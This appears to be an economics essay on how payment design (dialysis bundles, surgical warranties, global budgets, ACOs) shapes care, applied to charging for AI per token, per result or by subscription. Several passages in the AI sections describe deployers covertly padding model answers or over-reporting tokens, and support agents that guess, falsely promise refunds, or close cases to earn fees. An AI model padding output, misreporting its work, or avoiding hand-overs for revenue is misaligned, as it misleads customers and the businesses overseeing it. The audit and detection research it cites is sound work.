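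The method identifies the effect of a smaller dose on patients, regardless of why clinics reduced it. A new FDA label might also have had more effect where doses were highest, but that would not invalidate the comparison. The claim that the bundle caused the dose cut rests on separate evidence, mainly the timing and what happened with other drugs.

Clinics cut doses by 17.9% for the patients who benefited most from epoetin and by 26.1% for those who benefited least, and chains cut them by nearly twice as much as independent clinics. The least responsive patients had been getting the largest doses under the old system. Among them, deaths fell by 37.9% after the bundle and transfusions by 17.3%. Both figures come from a before-and-after comparison, and the fall in deaths is far larger than the altitude results could explain, so something else probably contributed. The most responsive patients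 did slightly worse, with more transfusions and a small rise in deaths.

### Disagreement about deaths and heart attacks

Chertow and colleagues (2016), whose study Eliason and colleagues discuss, also saw doses drop abruptly from late 2010, but they found no significant change in heart attacks, deaths from heart disease or deaths from all causes.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Death rates among dialysis patients were already falling before 2011, so a further drop of around 4% is hard to detect. Eliason and colleagues also found no significant change in deaths when they analyzed the trend without using altitude. The case that the bundle saved lives therefore depends on the altitude comparison being valid.

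Park and colleagues at the University of Florida followed patients for longer. They compared 253,859 people who started dialysis between 2006 and 2010 with 227,705 who started between 2012 and 2016, according to Healio's *Researchers identify outcomes of 2011 CMS bundled payment policy on anemia care*. In the later group, the risk of death was 13% lower, stroke 17% lower and heart failure 14% lower, but the risk of a heart attack was 4% higher, according to the American Society of Nephrology (ASN, 2022).

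A rise in heart attacks is medically plausible because severe anaemia can strain the heart, and the share of patients with very low haemoglobin (under 9 grams per decilitre) rose from 5% in 2006 to 9% in 2016. But Park and colleagues could not separate the effect of the payment change from that of the new label, and their figures also reflect any other changes in dialysis care over the decade. The cause of the 13% fall in deaths is uncertain for the same reasons.

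The most consistent finding is a rise in transfusions, which occurred in all of these studies that measured them. In the figures from Park and colleagues, transfusions later declined. Deaths probably did not increase and may have fallen a little. The effect on heart attacks is still uncertain.

### The costs that moved elsewhere

The bundle did not cover blood transfusions. Dialysis clinics rarely give them, so when a patient's anaemia became serious, a hospital treated it and Medicare paid the hospital separately. The clinic paid for the epoetin that might have prevented the transfusion, so it saved money by using less.

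By the estimates above, cutting a patient's dose by 10,000 units a month raises the chance of a transfusion that month by nearly 0.6 percentage points. The clinic saves about $90. If a transfusion costs other parties $5,000, the expected extra cost is $29 and the cut saves money overall, even before any benefit to the patient's heart. If it costs them $20,000, the expected extra cost is $115 and the cut loses money overall. The clinic saves $90 either way, so it has the same financial incentive to cut the dose.

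In *Effects of the prospective payment system on anemia management* (2016), Wetmore, Tzivelekis and colleagues used Medicare bills from 2009 to 2011 to study where anaemia care took place. One of the researchers worked for Amgen, which had lost sales. According to the 2023 review, some of this care moved from clinics to hospitals, which is consistent with the other studies.

Similarly, in treating bone disease, clinics cut back on the vitamin D injections they now had to pay for, while more patients received cinacalcet, a tablet that Medicare covered under its separate prescription drug programme. Medicare's rules barred clinics from replacing drugs inside the bundle with drugs outside it, but such a rule is hard to enforce when a doctor can defend either treatment for an individual patient.

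Medicare had expected clinics to cut back too far on care, so it created a quality programme that could reduce a clinic's payments by up to 2%. At first, one of the programme's measures was the share of patients whose haemoglobin was too low. Medicare dropped the measure in 2011, after the FDA stopped recommending a minimum level, and the share of such patients rose sharply. Eliason and colleagues think the measure had been keeping doses higher. The FDA's new label could also explain the rise, since it came only weeks before Medicare announced the change. MedPAC worried at the time that clinics were no longer held responsible for transfusions that better anaemia care would have prevented.

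A wider bundle that included transfusions would have removed the incentive to shift those costs, but it would also have made clinics responsible for hospital bills they only partly control. Budgets for a whole population are the widest bundles, since they leave very little care outside the fixed sum.

### Who kept the savings

When Virginia Mason and Intermountain improved their care, much of the saving went to insurers, but dialysis clinics kept what they saved on drugs under Medicare's bundled price. Congress had told Medicare to base that price on drug use in 2007, so Medicare kept paying for doses that clinics no longer gave. GAO estimated that a price based on actual use would have reduced Medicare's $10.1 billion dialysis bill for 2011 by $650 million to $880 million.

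GAO treated this as waste and urged Congress to require regular updates of the price, but for the clinics it was the reward for changing. Updates can preserve that reward if Medicare bases them on average use across all clinics, because one clinic's cuts barely affect the average and it can still profit by using less than its competitors. If Medicare instead reset each clinic's price to match that clinic's own costs, a clinic that economised would soon lose the gain.

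Medicare benefited in other ways. It had set the initial price to cut its expected payments by 2%, and fewer patients were hospitalized with heart problems. Duke Health's *Medicare reimbursements shape hemodialysis care trends* reports that Medicare's overall spending on dialysis fell by about 0.4% after growing at around 2% a year, though other changes at the time make it hard to attribute the whole shift to the bundle.

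### A price that includes the complications

In 2006 Geisinger, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, began offering what newspapers called surgery with a warranty. Its flat price for planned heart bypass surgery covered the tests beforehand, the operation, the hospital stay and any related care over the following 90 days, including treatment for complications.

Geisinger's flat price included only half of the past cost of complications. If a bypass without complications costs $30,000 and complications have added an average of $4,000 per patient, the flat price would be $32,000. The hospital would lose an average of $2,000 per patient if complication costs stayed the same, break even if it halved them, and keep any further savings.

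The surgeons agreed on 40 steps that every patient should receive, such as particular drugs at particular times, and built them into the hospital's routine. They reported that within months nearly every patient was getting all 40, and that stays became shorter and charges fell. But their study, which compared these patients with those treated the year before, was too small to show whether the programme prevented deaths or serious complications.

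Geisinger was also unusual because it employed its surgeons and first offered the price to members of its own insurance plan. The organisation as a whole could therefore gain even if the hospital did not, as with Intermountain's work on newborn babies. An independent hospital would have needed an outside insurer to agree to the price, and would have risked losing money on a run of difficult cases. Geisinger's example shows that a provider can include the treatment of complications in the price, but gives little idea of how many would choose to.

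### When providers can choose

Medicare tested bundled payment for hip and knee replacements in a randomised trial, which makes the results easier to trust than Geisinger's. Hospitals assigned to the new payment had to take part, and Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) compared them with hospitals that Medicare still paid in the usual way.

In Eliason and colleagues' summary of the findings, patients at the bundled hospitals were less likely to go on to further care, such as a stay in a nursing facility, and this lowered the total cost of their treatment. They were no more likely to be readmitted or to visit an emergency department. Hospitals saved on care after the operation, which others had previously paid for, apparently without harming patients on those two measures.

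In a separate paper based on the trial, Einav and colleagues (2020) found effects of equal size on patients outside Medicare's bundle. A hospital that reorganises its discharge planning for one group of patients presumably finds it simpler to do the same for everyone. This eases the worry that reform by a single payer leaves the old incentives in place for other patients, at least where the treatment is routine.

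Medicare had planned to run the trial for five years, but partway through it unexpectedly made participation voluntary for half of the hospitals assigned to the bundle. Einav and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to stay if they had changed their practice a great deal while the programme was compulsory, or if they could raise their revenue under the bundle without changing anything.

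Two hypothetical hospitals show why the second group is a problem. Each performs one operation, and Medicare sets the bundled price at $25,000. The first hospital's patients already cost Medicare $22,000, and the second's cost $29,000.

| Arrangement | First hospital | Second hospital | Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bundle | $22,000 | $29,000 | $51,000 |
| Compulsory bundle | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
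| Voluntary bundle | $25,000 (joins) | $29,000 (stays out) | $54,000 |

If the bundle is voluntary, the first hospital joins and collects an extra $3,000 without changing its care. The second, where the bundle could have done the most good, has no reason to join. Medicare pays more than it did without the bundle, for the same care.

Einav and colleagues concluded that these wasteful payments to hospitals made the actual voluntary programme worse for society than the old payment system. They also found that a different design could have reduced this waste. In the example, Medicare could base its prices partly on each hospital's past costs, offering the first hospital $21,500 and the second $28,000. The first would then profit only by cutting its costs further, though it might decline the offer. The second might join if it thought it could save more than $1,000.

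Self-selection also makes many earlier studies of bundles hard to interpret. Before the trial, Medicare invited hospitals to volunteer for bundled payments covering various treatments. Researchers found lower costs and similar quality for joint replacements, but more readmissions and repeat operations after one type of back surgery. Hospitals that expected to do well were probably the most likely to volunteer, so the volunteers' savings may overstate what a compulsory bundle would save at other hospitals.

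## Charging for AI by the message or by the result

An AI deployer that switches from charging by the token or message to charging by the result is in the same position as a dialysis clinic under the bundle, because each extra message adds to its costs but not its revenue. The deployer no longer has a reason to prolong a conversation, but it may have a stronger reason to avoid handing a difficult case to a person.

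### What metered pricing discourages

Under metered pricing, a safety measure that reduces the amount of work costs the deployer

lost margin = units not sold × (price per unit − variable cost per unit)

The table shows how revenue changes in five invented cases. The first three use Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the hand-over case uses a price of $0.10 per message.

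| Safety measure | What happens | Revenue without it | Revenue with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Model declines in 100 tokens instead of writing 5,000 | $0.20 | $0.004 |
| Shorter answer | Model writes 500 tokens instead of 800 | $0.032 | $0.020 |
| Early stop | Agent that reads 100,000 tokens per step stops at step 10 of 50 | $40 | $8 |
| Spending cap | Business limits an agent stuck in a loop to $100 | $250 | $100 |
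| Hand-over | A person takes over after 4 of 10 messages | $1.00 | $0.40 |

Stopping an agent early costs the deployer far more than a refusal because an agent typically rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. If the deployer spends 15 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, it loses about $27 of margin from the early stop.

Under metered pricing, deployers earn more from safety measures that use more tokens, such as double-checking refunds or reasoning for longer before acting. They therefore have a financial reason to prefer that the AI run more checks rather than stop, even where stopping is safer.

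A deployer with more demand than computing capacity loses less, because it can sell the unused tokens to other customers. Deployers also have some reason to offer caps, since a business that gets a $250 bill for an agent stuck in a loop may go elsewhere, but customers can only object to waste they can see.

### Billing for tokens that the customer cannot count

A customer sees the text a model writes but not how the model split it into tokens, and the same text can be split in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest company could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

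Falsely reporting extra tokens costs the company nothing, so whatever it charges for them is profit. It could also take customers from honest rivals by advertising half their price per token and reporting twice as many tokens.

Requiring companies to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token would help, because unlikely ways of dividing text into tokens would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is, in general, too hard to compute efficiently. But a simple shortcut allowed overcharging of between 0.28% and 11.2% with one small Llama model set to write unusually varied text, depending on how strictly the rules defined a plausible token.

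Their remedy is to charge by the character, since "Damascus" has eight letters however the model divides it. They prove that, among prices that add up a charge for each piece of text, only this one removes the incentive. A company can keep its average margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $40 per million tokens and four characters per token, the new price is $10 per million characters.

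The margin then depends on how many characters the text averages per token. If computing costs $6 per million tokens, the margin is 85% at four characters per token and 70% at two.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a test for companies that keep charging by the token. A trusted auditor sends the company a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would need on average to produce that exact text, then subtracts the estimate from the number the company reported.

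An honest company's differences cancel out over time. The auditor combines them into a running score that starts at 1, then flags the company if the score passes 20. In experiments, the test detected over-reporting within about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company.

The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities. If the model is private, its owner would have to grant that access or a regulator would have to demand it. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits can fail when they rely on evidence supplied by the audited company, and calls for evidence that the company does not control.

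Neither remedy rewards companies for caution, because a company that bills honestly by the character still earns less from a refusal or a short answer and more from a wordy model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested how far a company could exploit this by covertly steering its model towards longer answers. On four open models, average length rose more than tenfold while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

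They also designed a test that outsiders can run. The tester sends a question twice, the second time with added text that encourages a longer answer. The added text makes a normal answer much longer, but has much less effect if the company is already padding its answers. The test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services.

A flag doesn't prove cheating, since a service might be wordy for innocent reasons. Chen and colleagues also count any undisclosed lengthening, even if the company meant to improve its answers. But if even a few of the seven are padding answers for money, metered pricing is already making models' answers longer, the opposite effect of a safety measure that shortens them.

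### Two contracts that charge by the result

Per-result pricing is spreading, especially in customer support. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. The Information reports in *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* that OpenAI has begun offering it to some large customers.

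The terms differ in ways that matter for safety. The table compares Intercom's agent Fin with the customer agent from HubSpot, which sells customer-management software. "Business" means the company that buys the agent, and "customer" means the person who chats with it.

| | Fin | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.99 per outcome | $0.50 per resolved conversation |
| Resolved when | The customer confirms it, or asks for nothing more for 24 hours after an answer | The agent gave a sourced answer or performed an action, and the customer triggered no hand-over within 72 hours |
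| Who decides | Intercom, by automatic rules | HubSpot, by automatic rules |
| Hand-over to a person | Free, unless the business built it into a procedure | Free if the customer asks for a person or triggers a hand-over rule |
| Customer returns | Intercom cancels the charge if the customer reopens the same conversation | The charge stands after 72 hours, and a second resolution costs another $0.50 |

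Both companies count a customer's silence as a resolution, so they charge the same for a customer who gets a wrong answer, gives up and telephones instead as for a satisfied one. Under Fin's pricing rules, Intercom charges when a frustrated customer leaves, but not when the agent detects the frustration and brings in a person. The price excludes the cost of the phone call, as the dialysis bundle excluded transfusions. Intercom describes a stricter standard in its marketing. In Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, it claims to count only cases in which the customer's problem was confirmed as solved.

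Under Fin's rules, Intercom earns $0.99 if the agent guesses at an answer and the customer leaves, but nothing if the agent asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply. Not charging for unanswered questions protects businesses from paying for abandoned chats, but it gives Intercom a small reason to build an agent that guesses.

Under the rules in HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a complaint after 72 hours doesn't undo the charge. If the agent falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way, HubSpot will often have earned its fee before the customer finds out. If the customer returns to the email thread after four days and the agent resolves the case again, HubSpot earns a total of $1.00 from a problem the agent should have solved the first time.

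Since May 2026, Zendesk, another customer-service software company, has waited 72 hours and then had a language model read the conversation. It charges only if the model judges that the agent solved the problem. Zendesk calls cases that end quietly but fail this check "contained" and doesn't charge for them or for hand-overs.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether per-result pricing changes the quality of support or the number of cases that reach a person. HubSpot reported that its agent resolved 65% of conversations, but that figure describes the agent under the old price, because HubSpot gave it when announcing the switch from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. The switch took effect on a single date, 14 April, so HubSpot could compare how often the agent handed cases to a person before and after it.

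Companies' published resolution rates can't replace such a study, because the definitions change. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* explains that the reported rate now includes contained cases. If 50 of every 100 conversations pass the check and another 20 are contained, the rate rises from 50% to 70% even though the service hasn't changed.

### A support agent that hands over risky cases

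Suppose an agent's conversations last 10 messages, and each message costs the deployer $0.04 in computing. The deployer can charge $0.10 per message or $0.99 per resolved case. (The per-message price is a little high compared with My AskAI's *Usage costs*, which lists $0.10 for a support ticket's first message and $0.04 for each later one.) A safety rule hands risky cases, such as disputed payments, to a person after message 4.

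| | $0.10 per message | $0.99 per result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes the case | 10 × $0.06 = $0.60 | $0.99 − $0.40 = $0.59 |
| Agent hands over after message 4 | 4 × $0.06 = $0.24 | $0 − $0.16 = −$0.16 |
| Shortfall per case handed over | $0.36 | $0.75 |

The deployer earns almost the same from a finished case either way, but the safety rule costs it twice as much under per-result pricing. The comparison depends on the price:

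per-result shortfall = price of the result − cost of the messages not sent

A hand-over costs the deployer more under per-result pricing than under metering whenever the price per result exceeds what the remaining messages would have sold for, which is $0.60 here. At HubSpot's price of $0.50 per result, the shortfall would be $0.26, less than under metering.

The shortfall also depends on when the agent notices the risk. If it does so only after message 8, the shortfall falls to $0.12 under metering but rises to $0.91 under per-result pricing, because the deployer has paid for most of the work and is close to its fee. Cheaper computing also increases the per-result shortfall. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom first expected each $0.99 resolution to cost it $1.21. At that cost per conversation, the deployer in the example would lose only about $0.26 by handing over after message 4. If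 computing became almost free, it would lose nearly the full $0.99.

HubSpot's old price of $1.00 per conversation had the opposite effect, because a deployer paid that way keeps the dollar after a hand-over and saves $0.24 in computing. But it also gets paid even if its agent never solves anything.

These incentives mainly affect the deployer's choices, such as how readily the agent admits uncertainty by default, because the business can write its own hand-over rules.

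### Paying for hand-overs or charging for mistakes

The simplest fix is to pay the deployer $0.75 for each justified hand-over. It would then earn $0.75 − $0.16 = $0.59 after message 4, the same as for a finished case.

If the deployer could decide which hand-overs were justified, this payment would be easy to exploit. An agent that handed over every customer after one message would earn $0.71 per case, more than it earns by solving the problem. Intercom avoids this by charging only for hand-overs that the business designed. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* describes the rule, which took effect on 12 March 2026. When a business writes a hand-over into one of Fin's step-by-step procedures, Intercom charges the full $0.99 for it. It doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person or when the agent hands over under the business's general escalation rules.

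At the example's costs, Intercom would earn $0.83 from a hand-over written into a procedure, $0.24 more than from solving the problem. If the business put the same instruction in its general escalation rules, Intercom would lose $0.16. The customer would get the same treatment, but the business would save $0.99, so a business that watches its bill will tend to use the general rules. Intercom also isn't paid when the agent hands over a case because of a risk nobody foresaw, though the agent's own caution matters most in those cases.

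HubSpot's wording seems to go further, because only a hand-over that the customer triggers cancels the charge. If the agent gave one sourced answer and then transferred the customer on its own initiative because its confidence had dropped, HubSpot would apparently still charge $0.50.

The other fix is to charge the deployer for wrongly closed cases. Suppose that without the safety rule the agent closes every risky case and gets 10% of them wrong. The deployer gains $0.75 per risky case by ignoring the rule, so each wrong closure must cost it $0.75 ÷ 0.10 = $7.50 to cancel the gain. That could be a $0.99 refund plus a $6.51 charge. If the business discovers only half of the wrong closures, each one it discovers must cost the deployer $15, which is the refund plus a $14.01 charge.

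The charge removes the reason to ignore the rule, but the deployer still loses $0.16 on every case it hands over. If 5% of cases are risky, it can restore its average margin by raising its fee from $0.99 to about $1.03.

A charge for mistakes also has an advantage over a payment for hand-overs, because it applies to risks the business did not foresee. At $7.50 per mistake, the deployer does better by handing over any case with more than a 10% chance of a wrong closure, whether or not a rule covers it. A routine case with a 1% chance has an expected charge of 7.5 cents, so the agent should finish it.

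The penalty should not equal the harm, though, because the deployer doesn't pay the staff who take over. Suppose a wrong closure costs the business $200 and a member of staff costs $5 per case. Handing over a case saves $0.24 on computing, so it costs $4.76 overall and is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 2.4%. A total penalty of about $31.50 per mistake would lead the deployer to hand over at that point. A $200 penalty would lead it to hand over at 0.4%, sending staff many cases that the agent could have handled safely.

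### Who can check the count

All of these payments depend on someone deciding whether the agent solved the problem or whether a hand-over was justified. The deployer has the record of the conversation and usually makes the decision, and it earns more when the decision is favourable. Zendesk uses a language model to make the decision, which is stricter than using a timer, but Zendesk runs the model itself. Atlassian also runs the language model that judges its own support agent, according to its *About customer service agent resolutions*. A company that controls both the agent and the judge could, without outright fraud, train the agent to end conversations in ways the judge scores favourably.

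Businesses can check some of this work. Zendesk shows them which tier it assigned to each conversation and why, and lets them trace their usage to individual tickets. In November 2026, Zendesk announced plans in which businesses set a budget for outcomes. Zendesk still evaluates each outcome itself, and the budget limits the bill without making the count more accurate.

A business also has evidence that the deployer lacks, such as phone calls, payment disputes and cancelled accounts. It could check a random sample of closed cases against that evidence and apply the error rate to all of them. Suppose the agent closes 2,000 risky cases in a year, and staff reread 200 of them and find 20 wrong closures, or 10%. Under the contract, the business then charges the deployer $7.50 for each of an estimated 200 wrong closures, or $1,500 in total. The deployer gained the same amount by ignoring the safety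 rule 2,000 times at $0.75 each. At ten minutes per case, the rereading takes about 33 hours, which would cost most businesses about as much as the penalty brings in. Rereading therefore makes sense mainly where a wrong closure does serious damage.

The business also has a reason to cheat, because each reread case stands for ten, so every one it labels as wrongly closed earns it $75. An independent reviewer could settle disputes, and both sides could agree in advance on what counts as wrong, such as a refund that breaks the written policy. Even an honest reviewer would miss some harm. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, the customer may accept the answer, thank the agent and never contact the business again. Fin's rules would count the thanks as a confirmed resolution.

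## Fixed budgets, shared savings and flat subscriptions

A deployer paid per result still earns more when it closes more cases. A global budget removes that link between work and income, so a hospital saves money on any work it avoids.

Suppose an admission would bring a hospital $20,000 and cost it $12,000 in variable costs. If better outpatient care prevents the admission, a hospital paid by the stay loses its $8,000 margin, while one on a global budget keeps the $12,000. The adoption sum shrinks to:

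change in profit = variable cost avoided − cost of the measure

A hospital on a fixed budget saves just as much by turning away a patient who needed admission, so payers that fix budgets usually measure quality too.

### Massachusetts's Alternative Quality Contract

In 2009 Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private insurer, began offering groups of doctors, some of them with hospitals, a yearly budget for all the care of the members they looked after. Groups with sicker patients got larger budgets. Each group kept part of any savings and paid part of any overspending.

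Song and colleagues compared people covered by the contract during its first eight years with privately insured people in other states. *Alternative Payment Models and Diabetes Outcomes* summarises their finding that average annual medical spending per member rose $461 less under the contract. Scores for controlling blood pressure, and blood sugar in people with diabetes, rose from 75% in 2009 to 85% in 2016.

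Blue Cross saved more on medical claims than it paid out in quality bonuses and shares of savings only in the later years. In 2012, Massachusetts also set a statewide target for health spending growth, so the contract may not account for the whole $461.

*The Theory of Value‐Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care* attributes the success to stability. Each contract ran for five years, and a group could predict how its budget would change. This stability matters for prevention that pays off slowly, like the diabetes programmes that lost money for years before saving any. A review, *The Effect of Network-Level Payment Models on Care Network Performance*, lists a 2016 study in which patients under the contract used stop-smoking treatment more. The Group Health Cooperative in Seattle had found no predictable return on this kind of care.

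### Maryland's hospital budgets

The Massachusetts contract covered only one insurer's members, so a hospital could still profit from admitting other patients. Maryland's budgets are broader because they cover most hospitals' revenue from all payers.

Hospitals still send bills, but they adjust their prices during the year to meet the budget. Suppose a hospital has a budget of $100 million and expects 5,000 stays at $20,000 each. If prevention reduces stays to 4,800, the hospital raises its price to about $20,830 and still collects $100 million. It also saves the variable cost of 200 stays. The state limits how far prices can move, which stops a hospital from closing half its wards and collecting the same income.

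The evidence on results is mixed. RTI International, which evaluated the programme for CMS, estimated in 2019 that Medicare had spent $975 million less in Maryland than it otherwise would have, a reduction of 2.8%. Roberts and colleagues (2018) compared Maryland counties with similar counties elsewhere and found no consistent evidence of lower hospital use in the first two years. The two studies cover different periods, and hospitals may have needed time to adapt. The budgets also left out most doctors, who still billed for each service and decided whether to admit patients.

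### The risk of too little care

*Spillover Effects of Medicare Advantage on Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries With Prostate Cancer* warns that under Maryland's approach, hospitals might reduce essential care and might prefer healthier patients to those with several illnesses. Adjusting a budget for illness reduces the preference for healthier patients only as far as the adjustment is accurate.

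Blue Cross tried to discourage physician groups from saving money by neglecting patients. It made each group's share of the savings depend on its quality scores as well as its spending, as *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care* describes. Suppose good scores entitled a group to 70% of a $1 million saving and poor scores to 40%. A group that saved the money by neglecting its diabetic patients, and scored poorly as a result, would receive $400,000 instead of $700,000.

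Quality scores protect only the care they measure. The contract used 64 measures, and most had nothing to do with mental health. Only 5 of the first 12 contracts made groups financially responsible for mental-health care. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* reports that over three years patients used slightly fewer mental-health services in the groups that bore this risk, but not in the others. Spending on mental health did not change in either. The drop may have included visits of little value, but it occurred where groups saved money by providing less care and the quality scores offered little protection.

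### Medicare's accountable care organisations

Medicare's largest experiment keeps the old payments and adds a share of any savings. It works through accountable care organisations (ACOs), which are groups of doctors, hospitals or both that take responsibility for the cost and quality of care for an assigned group of patients. After each year, Medicare compares its spending on those patients with a benchmark based on the ACO's past spending and the regional average.

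If spending is below the benchmark and the group meets quality standards, Medicare pays the group a share of the difference, which was 40% to 75% in 2024 (Congressional Budget Office, 2024). Some groups must also repay part of any spending above the benchmark. The main version, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, covered about 11 million people in 2023.

Because the members still bill for each service, the effect of preventing an admission depends on whether the group owns the hospital. In the earlier example of a $20,000 admission, a group of primary-care doctors would not have received that money, so it gains its share of the saving without losing revenue from the admission. A group that owns the hospital gains the same share but loses the $8,000 margin.

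| Share of savings kept | Physician group | Group that owns the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +$8,000 | $0 |
| 50% | +$10,000 | +$2,000 |
| 75% | +$15,000 | +$7,000 |

A hospital gains from shared savings only when its share of the savings exceeds its contribution margin as a fraction of the price, which is 40% here. The share must also cover the cost of the prevention programme. James estimated that more than half of the savings from better care is unused capacity, which suggests that many hospitals would need a share well above 40%.

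### Do hospitals save less because they lose revenue?

If lost revenue holds hospitals back, physician groups should save Medicare more than groups that include a hospital. *Medicare Spending after 3 Years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Medicare claims from 2009 to 2015. For groups that joined in 2012, 2013 and 2014, it compared the change in spending on their patients after joining with the change over the same period among local patients whose doctors were outside the programme. The table gives the difference between the two changes, per patient, in 2015.

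| Year of joining | Physician groups | Hospital-integrated groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −$474 | −$169 | $305 |
| 2013 | −$342 | −$18 | $324 |
| 2014 | −$156 | +$88 | $244 |

The physician groups that joined in 2012 cut spending by 4.9%. Among the hospital-integrated groups, only the 2012 entrants cut spending by a statistically significant amount. After bonuses, physician groups saved Medicare $256.4 million in 2015, while bonuses to the hospital-integrated groups cancelled out their spending reductions.

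The gap is similar in all three cohorts, even though both kinds of group did better the longer they had been in the programme. That fits an incentive that persists from year to year better than a slow start by hospitals. AJMC's *Physician ACOs Associated With Growing MSSP Savings Over 3 Years* (2018), an article on the study, adds that 45% of physician-only groups earned a bonus in 2016, compared with 23% of groups that included a hospital.

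However, the Congressional Budget Office gives a second explanation for the same pattern. Physician groups write the prescriptions and make the referrals, so they can steer patients away from low-value care directly, while a hospital has to persuade doctors to do so. Groups also chose whether to join, so the most capable physician groups may have been the ones that volunteered.

Decisions made inside the hospital, where it has the most influence, can help separate the two explanations. *Hospital Participation in Medicare ACOs* (2025) used 15.7 million emergency visits to compare 995 hospitals that joined an ACO between 2012 and 2017 with hospitals that did not. Up to five years after joining, the hospitals were no less likely to admit emergency patients. The estimated change was a rise of 0.57 percentage points (margin of error −0.12 to +1.27), so any reduction must have been tiny. Length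 of stay and the cost of each emergency episode did not fall either.

This supports the lost-revenue explanation, but a weak incentive would have produced the same result. Hospital-led groups often have less than 10% of their revenue tied to such contracts, and emergency staff usually can't tell which patients belong to the ACO. Hospitals that could lose money under their contracts behaved no differently from the rest. The study also missed any patients whom better primary care had kept out of the emergency department, and physician groups probably make most of their savings by preventing those visits.

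Premier, a company that works for hospitals, attributes the gap between physician-led and hospital-led groups mostly to where groups choose to operate and how Medicare assigns patients to them. That is a reasonable objection to Medicare's own figures, which measure savings against benchmarks. CMS's *Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Results* (2025), for example, reports net savings of $319 per person for mostly physician-led groups and $180 for mostly hospital-led groups. The objection is weaker against McWilliams and colleagues, who compared each group with its own past and with its neighbours.

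ACO REACH, a newer Medicare programme, showed the same division in 2023. According to Global Relay's *Hospital-led accountable care orgs increased Medicare spending, says CMS*, hospital-led groups drove a 0.8% overall rise in Medicare's spending, while physician-led groups saved money. Lost revenue is probably a large part of why hospitals save less, though nobody has separated its effect from that of doctors' greater control over care.

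### What Medicare gained, and how benchmarks reward the wrong groups

The programme has probably saved Medicare money overall. *Budgetary Impact of the Medicare Shared Savings Program on Traditional Medicare* (Khullar, Schpero and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ACOs reduced spending by $20.1 billion to $29.2 billion between 2012 and 2023. Medicare paid $15.8 billion of that back to them as bonuses and kept the remaining $4.3 billion to $13.4 billion. Earlier researchers estimated a net loss, mainly because they relied on results from the first few years, before savings had grown.

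LaPointe (2026), in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*, reports record savings of $7.4 billion for 2025, of which Medicare kept $2.5 billion. These are CMS's figures, and they measure savings against a benchmark, not against what would have happened otherwise.

Setting the benchmark is difficult. Suppose a group spends $10,000 per patient, cuts this to $9,500 and keeps half the difference, or $250. When its contract ends, Medicare resets the benchmark to $9,500, and the group earns nothing for keeping its spending at that level and does not recover any hospital revenue it gave up.

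Medicare softened this in 2017 by blending the regional average into the benchmark. If the region spends $10,000 per patient, the group spends $9,500, and the two figures count equally, the new benchmark is $9,750 and the group still earns $125 per patient. But, as with voluntary bundles, a group that was already spending $9,500 before joining can now collect money without changing anything. The Congressional Budget Office cites evidence that more low-spending groups began joining after the change.

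Benchmarks based on a group's own past spending reward groups that start out inefficient. In 2026 Srivastava and colleagues found that groups that were less efficient when they joined earned bonuses more often. AJMC quotes their warning of "a revolving door for inefficient ACOs that only marginally improve".

### A flat subscription as a fixed budget

A flat subscription is the closest counterpart in AI to a fixed budget, because extra messages raise the deployer's computing costs but not its revenue.

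The hypothetical chatbot that lost $70,000 a month on a safety feature earned its margin from use. Suppose instead that its 1,000,000 users each pay a flat $3.00 a month and cost $1.00 to serve, which leaves the same $2.00 margin. When the feature cuts use by 3%, revenue stays the same and the computing bill falls by $30,000. The feature still costs $10,000 to run, so the company is now better off:

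$0 + $30,000 − $10,000 + $0 = +$20,000

The result assumes that nobody cancels. Each cancellation loses the company about $2.00 of margin, so the gain disappears if about 10,000 people, or 1% of users, leave because of the feature. At a higher fee, fewer cancellations would erase the gain.

| Monthly fee | Margin per subscriber | Loss of subscribers that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2 | 1.0% |
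| $8 | $7 | 0.3% |
| $20 | $19 | 0.1% |

A small rise in cancellations would use up the 1% allowance. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month and 50,000 new ones replace them, the total holds steady at 1,000,000. If the feature raised the monthly cancellation rate from 5% to 5.05%, the total would gradually fall by about 1%, erasing the company's gain.

A company would struggle to detect a change that small. If it gave the feature to a random half of its subscribers for a month, the difference in cancellation rates would have a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points, nearly twice the effect it was looking for, but the fall in use would be clear within days. Managers who can't measure renewals precisely enough will be tempted to treat use as a forecast of renewals, which makes a feature that reduces use look like a loss even when it saves money.

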